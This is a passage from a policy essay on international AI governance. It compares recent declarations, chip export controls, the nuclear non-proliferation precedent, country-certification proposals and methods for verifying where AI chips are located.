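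The Paris Call would give poorer countries access to some test results but offers them no funds or computing power. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A regulator in Freetown could then read the results for a model it has no means to test. Governments also recognised that laws should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, which is close to what Barbados wants. But they set no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked teeth. On serious incidents, the signatories promised to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

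### No mention of export controls

None of the four texts mentions export controls on chips. The New Delhi signatories came closest when they recognised that "removing structural barriers" to AI research infrastructure can help science. A Brazilian official could count an American licence requirement as such a barrier, while an American official could say the phrase refers to high prices and unreliable electricity.

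The omission in New Delhi is easy to explain, because the United States would have refused to criticise the controls and China would have refused to approve them. But China took no part in the Pax Silica statement, so its objections can't explain the omission there. Several Pax Silica partners had their own reasons to avoid the subject. India and the Emirates had been in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule, and Singapore's companies came under a licence requirement five months after the summit. The United States also had little reason to ask for approval of the controls, since it can refuse a licence without anyone's consent.

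The omission of chip controls is most surprising in the Paris Call, because its signatories were worried about dangerous models, and developers need chips to train them. But the signatories wrote the text for developers that accept oversight, whereas chip controls mainly target developers that a government doesn't trust. The signatory governments also differ in their power over chips. The Netherlands and Japan can restrict the supply of chip-making machines, while Sierra Leone has no comparable power.

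A country that signs a text without mentioning export controls has not accepted them. Brazil, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration nine months before BIS extended the licence requirement to the country. Its government has said publicly only that it is assessing the effects.

### What the Geneva consultation ranked

In the consultation before the first Global Dialogue, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Brookings reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly in the more than 1,500 submissions. The results seem to measure priorities directly.

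A ranking like this shows the order of a group's priorities, but not how far apart they are. The order can even depend on how someone adds up the answers. Suppose 100 governments rank five topics. Fifty-five put capacity-building first and safety second, while 45 put safety first and capacity-building last. Capacity-building wins on first choices, by 55 to 45. But its average rank is:

(55 × 1 + 45 × 5) ÷ 100 = 2.8

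The average rank of safety is:

(55 × 2 + 45 × 1) ÷ 100 = 1.55

A lower number is better, so safety wins easily by that method, although no government has changed its mind.

A group's ranking also doesn't show disagreements within the group. In Geneva, the EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to EEAS, while an American official stressed adoption and economic growth. Neither made capacity-building the main focus. Developing countries are a large majority of the UN's members, so their priorities can determine the ranking for governments as a whole.

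Many people in developing countries probably put safety first even where their governments did not, since so many of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and from civil society. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that poorer countries care about capacity and richer ones about safety. Capacity and safety also overlap, because a ministry needs trained engineers before it can test a model for dangerous faults.

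The ranking can't show what governments would give up. A government that puts capacity-building first might still refuse 10,000 chips if they came with American inspections. To find out, someone would have to ask governments to choose between packages, such as more chips with inspections or fewer chips without them.

### Ways to avoid choosing

Vague wording lets governments sign the same sentence for different reasons. The New Delhi charter promotes access to AI "while respecting national laws", which include American export controls. The Pax Silica statement uses the word "trusted" six times without defining it, so a government can't tell from it how to earn trust. Vague wording also means that nobody can later show that a signatory broke a commitment. But it did get both Washington and Beijing to endorse the New Delhi text, the only one of the four that both endorsed.

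Leaving out military AI removes the hardest security disputes from the agenda. The 2025 Paris summit left it out, as earlier summits had, and the General Assembly excluded it from the Dialogue. Governments discuss military uses elsewhere, for example in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain process, which Singapore's foreign minister mentioned in the Council debate. Separating military from civilian talks works reasonably well for autonomous weapons but badly for chips, because a hospital or an army can use the same H100.

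Governments can also pursue each claim in a different forum. The Netherlands endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Paris Call in November, while requiring export licences for ASML's advanced machines. The Dutch may see no contradiction between supporting wide access to AI and withholding a few sensitive goods. This arrangement serves Kenya less well. Kenya represented the Group of 77 through eight months of UN negotiations and helped to win a panel and a dialogue, but neither bound the US officials who decide on chip licences.

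Refusing to sign a non-binding text can reveal more than signing it, because a signature commits the signatory to little. Britain turned down the Paris statement in 2025 partly because it contained too little about national security. According to the Dutch list, Britain did sign a Paris text in 2026 that is mostly about security. The United States refused both times, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions in November 2026, and three large American developers signed without their government.

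Governments have settled one conflict between sovereignty and expertise. CSIS reports that many Western states wanted independent experts to choose the UN's scientific panel on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to shape it. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them, so each side got part of what it wanted. A similar bargain over chips would be harder because the supplier states already have the power to decide and would have to give some of it up.

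### The proposals of November 2026

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

A year is very little time, given that diplomats spent eight months negotiating the terms of the panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can give orders. Two days after Guterres spoke, a UN committee split over the Russian draft on AI governance. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to lead the work. Participants in a Brookings discussion also noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

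Britain has chosen a smaller forum, the G20. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris Call that the British government wanted to take international AI norms there in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

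The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its membership is selective but includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, so Britain would be negotiating with both leading AI powers and several countries that want better access to chips. The G20 normally works by consensus, so any of them could block the text.

Human oversight is probably the easiest of the four subjects to agree on, since Trump and Xi have already agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Independent checks will be harder to agree on because the American administration rejects international control. Equity could be covered under beneficial use, but the four subjects do not include who may buy chips. Even if the G20 adopted the whole compact with Brazilian and Indonesian support, companies in both countries would still need an American licence to buy an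 H100.

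## Combining common rules with conditional access

A government can support both American chip licences and common rules such as the Manchester Compact. The conflict is only over whether a supplier state decides alone who deserves chips or follows a standard that buyers helped to write. Governments have been arguing about the same question with uranium for half a century.

### The nuclear precedent

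Almost every state has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain behind it. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the states that have them promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors keep accounts of it, using seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. The timing of routine visits depends on the type of plant and the amount of material there, so a routine visit doesn't imply suspicion.

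The treaty also allows members to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply. It has therefore combined common rules with conditional access from the start.

A selective group later added its own conditions. In 1974 India, which had never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states responded by agreeing on shared export terms and forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and admits new ones only by consensus. In 1992 its members decided to sell only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities, not just the imported equipment, and most buyers had no vote on that decision.

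The treaty has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty isn't the only cause, since American and Soviet protection gave many allies less reason to want a bomb. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the programme's discovery depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

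States without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and accept inspection only at sites they choose. Iran and others also argued that the suppliers' extra conditions denied them technology the treaty had promised. In 2008, at American request, the suppliers exempted India from the full inspection condition, although India had built its weapons outside the treaty. Countries that had signed the treaty and complied with it could reasonably question what they had gained. Pakistan wanted similar treatment to India and didn't get it.

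### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of sensitive good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Most of the other differences make chips harder to control or make the controls more harmful. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while hospitals and armies can use the same chips, so mistakenly refusing someone chips does more damage. Inspectors can also seal a container of uranium, but once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the model and no longer needs most of the chips.

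The number of chips needed for a dangerous model also falls as developers find better methods. By contrast, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how the falling chip requirement would affect eight proposed agreements. They divided enforcement into tracking new chips, watching declared data centres and finding hidden data centres, and concluded that the last would fail first.

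Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. BIS's remote-access control starts at 760 H100s, which would draw only about one megawatt, well below that threshold. Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of those chips.

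The great powers also share fewer interests in AI than they did in nuclear weapons. They all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but the United States and China are competing to build frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress such differences, and suggests that several overlapping institutions may emerge instead of one agency.

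### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, developed the most detailed plan for letting a common body decide which countries qualify for trade. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards through a new International AI Organization.
2. Each government puts the standards into its own law. For example, it might license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 chips.
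3. The organisation checks whether a country has suitable laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.
5. In the strictest version, a country must adopt these trade bans to keep its own certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing an offender is costly, so each state hopes another will do it. If every member has already written the trade bans into law, they take effect unless governments act together to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one or two large markets left, many others could follow.

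Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country's regulators don't meet them. Countries that fall short can also get help. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

The certificate applies to a country, so national regulators would normally inspect the companies. A small state without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect them instead. Trager and colleagues suggest modelling the governing board on that of the IAEA, which reserves seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. They also suggest keeping a voice for countries without frontier developers. Malaysia would then have some influence over the standard, though less than the United States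 or China.

The suggested thresholds are out of date. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days, so the plan would now cover many models far from the frontier. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the figure. The plan also excludes military AI, although an army could use chips that a certified country bought for civilian purposes.

Belfield's version is stricter about chips, because its "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing any advanced chips. Governments would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features in the chips. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

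### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would start with a coalition instead of a common body. The United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, would form its core. Most other states could join if they accepted three linked commitments.

Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would coordinate export controls so that outsiders couldn't undermine the safety rules. Experts from a central organisation and from other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

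The benefits give poorer countries a reason to accept the restrictions. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, suggests letting them choose among cheap access to models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe also wants them to help design the package from the start, partly because the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear benefits disappointed many developing countries.

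However, a member could accept a shipment of chips and then leave. Access to a model hosted abroad avoids that problem because the provider can end that access. But the hold on Fable 5 showed that a benefit suppliers can safely withdraw gives the recipient little security.

Pax Silica is the closest existing group to O'Keefe's coalition, but it has no common safety rules for frontier AI and gives its members no right to chips. O'Keefe left open whether China would join, and warned that the scheme would be much weaker if China stayed outside and built its own advanced chips. That now looks more likely, although Huawei still produces only a small fraction as much computing power as Nvidia.

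### Checking where chips are and how people use them

Certification needs evidence, and a chip's location is the easier thing to check. One method, which BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Johor receives a response within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A response from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

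A smuggler can delay the chip's answer but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, or another computer near the server could answer for it. Even then, the test couldn't distinguish Johor from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait, and it wouldn't show who was using the chip.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares five ways to check a chip's location. It reports that only physical inspections and signal timing were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, though inspectors would still be useful for following up suspicious results.

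*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is more favourable to video, including live tours in which an auditor tells the data centre's staff where to point the camera. It also proposes using export checks as a trial for wider AI agreements. A supplier and a buyer could learn which methods work before governments had to rely on them in a treaty.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require such checks on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

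The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism, which could be periodic audits instead of signal timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can hide the evidence. The objection is sound, but unannounced audits would address it. In November, Congress was still negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill.

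Checking how people use chips is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks at declared data centres. If inspectors couldn't rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch off the chips. This could work technically, but few governments would accept it for the computers their hospitals use.

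A less intrusive approach is to monitor what enters and leaves data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could jointly monitor the entrances within two years. American inspectors set a precedent in 1988, when they began watching the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to data by collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world. An inspector could compare this evidence with what the operator had declared.

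| Check | What it can establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The chips are at the declared site that day | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Video tour | Much the same, at a distance | Possible within about a year; security disputed |
| Signal timing | A chip is within a certain distance | Technically promising; not yet required by law |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Nobody is secretly moving chips in or out | Possible within two years, on a 2025 estimate |
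| Evidence from network traffic | Whether declared computing matches actual use | Research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but cites an assessment that the strictest audits, which combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Governments could therefore start certifying chip locations fairly soon, but they can't yet promise to detect every forbidden use.

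### What would make a trust judgement acceptable

A buyer doesn't have to like a supplier's judgement to accept it as a rule. Five conditions would help:

- The supplier publishes its criteria, so a government knows what it must change.
- The supplier bases its judgement on evidence that the country concerned can see and challenge, with limited exceptions for intelligence sources.
- Someone who did not make the original decision hears appeals.
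- The supplier reviews the judgement on a fixed date, and a country that has met the criteria gets better terms.
- Suppliers take the same test, and failing it has consequences for them too.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, meets several of these conditions. It tells each country on its "grey list" what to fix. It put the United Arab Emirates on the list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country completed its assigned reforms. The Task Force also assesses its powerful members against the same standards. In 2016 it found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies, but it did not put the United States on the list.

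The table applies the five conditions to Malaysia, a middle-group country under the 2025 rule that BIS now lists as a diversion risk.

| Condition | Malaysia's position | What would meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | BIS has named the risk but no standard for leaving the list | A maximum rate of missing chips and a list of required controls |
| Evidence | Trade statistics and smuggling cases, but no public count of missing chips | Random location checks, with results that Malaysia can see |
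| Appeal | A company can appeal a refused licence to the head of BIS; Malaysia can only comment or negotiate | A panel that includes experts from outside both governments |
| Regular review | No fixed date | A yearly review |
| Same test for suppliers | American companies in Malaysia need no licence | The same checks at American-owned sites, in Malaysia and in the United States |

Random checks would not have to cover every chip. If 1% of the chips in Malaysia had gone missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time:

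1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

To detect a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips. They would also need a complete registry, because they can't look for a chip they don't know about. A percentage alone isn't enough to show how serious a loss is. If Malaysia had 200,000 advanced chips, a 1% loss would be 2,000, more than two and a half times the number at which BIS starts to restrict remote access for Chinese customers.

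Malaysia might fail such a test even though it has tightened its own export rules. It might also meet the location criterion while its data centres rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS would have to write a separate criterion for such rentals, and the means of checking them are weaker. Still, Malaysia's government would know whether to spend money on customs officers, data-centre inspections or checks on customers.

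American companies would have to take part for the test to be fair. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of diverted chips, so random checks in Texas would also have a practical purpose. If an American-owned data centre in Johor had more missing chips than its Malaysian neighbour, requiring a licence only from the neighbour would be hard to justify.

### Objections from suppliers and buyers

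Supplier governments could object that a published test takes away their discretion. A country might pass every check and then elect a hostile government or sign a military agreement with China. Smugglers can also study the criteria. These are good reasons to allow emergency refusals, but weaker reasons to keep the ordinary criteria secret, since most buyers are not smugglers.

Trager and colleagues avoid much of this objection by making certification necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, so the supplier could still refuse a certified country for other reasons. That would make the scheme more acceptable to Washington but less useful to Malaysia, which could pay for new regulators, admit inspectors and still get no chips. Malaysia would gain far more if certification guaranteed access, but Washington would probably not agree to that.

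A compromise would be to presume approval for certified countries. Washington could still refuse, but it would have to give reasons and review the decision within, for example, six months. Washington would lose some bargaining power under this arrangement, which buyers would see as an advantage.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Inspectors who examine how a company trains a model may learn valuable methods, and Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets. They propose leaving inspections of leading developers to national regulators. But China would then have to trust American officials' reports on OpenAI, and the United States would have to trust Chinese officials' reports on DeepSeek. Location checks reveal much less, so rivals could accept them more easily than checks on use.

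The offer of chips may also become less persuasive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. A certificate that promises access to Nvidia's chips will be worth less once Huawei has chips to export, so suppliers have a reason to negotiate early.

Buyers may see a tracking device in a chip as a foreign government's device in their own data centre. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls will preserve global trust in American technology. A chip that responds only to location requests is less worrying than one that an outsider can switch off, but buyers would need independent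 tests to know which they had bought.

Buyers can also object that others would still set the criteria for access, however fair those criteria looked. A Malaysian minister would have good reason to ask for a say in the criteria before agreeing to meet them. The IAEA's members elect 22 of the 35 governments on its board, so countries without advanced nuclear industries have a say in how it works. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides its export conditions without consulting that board.
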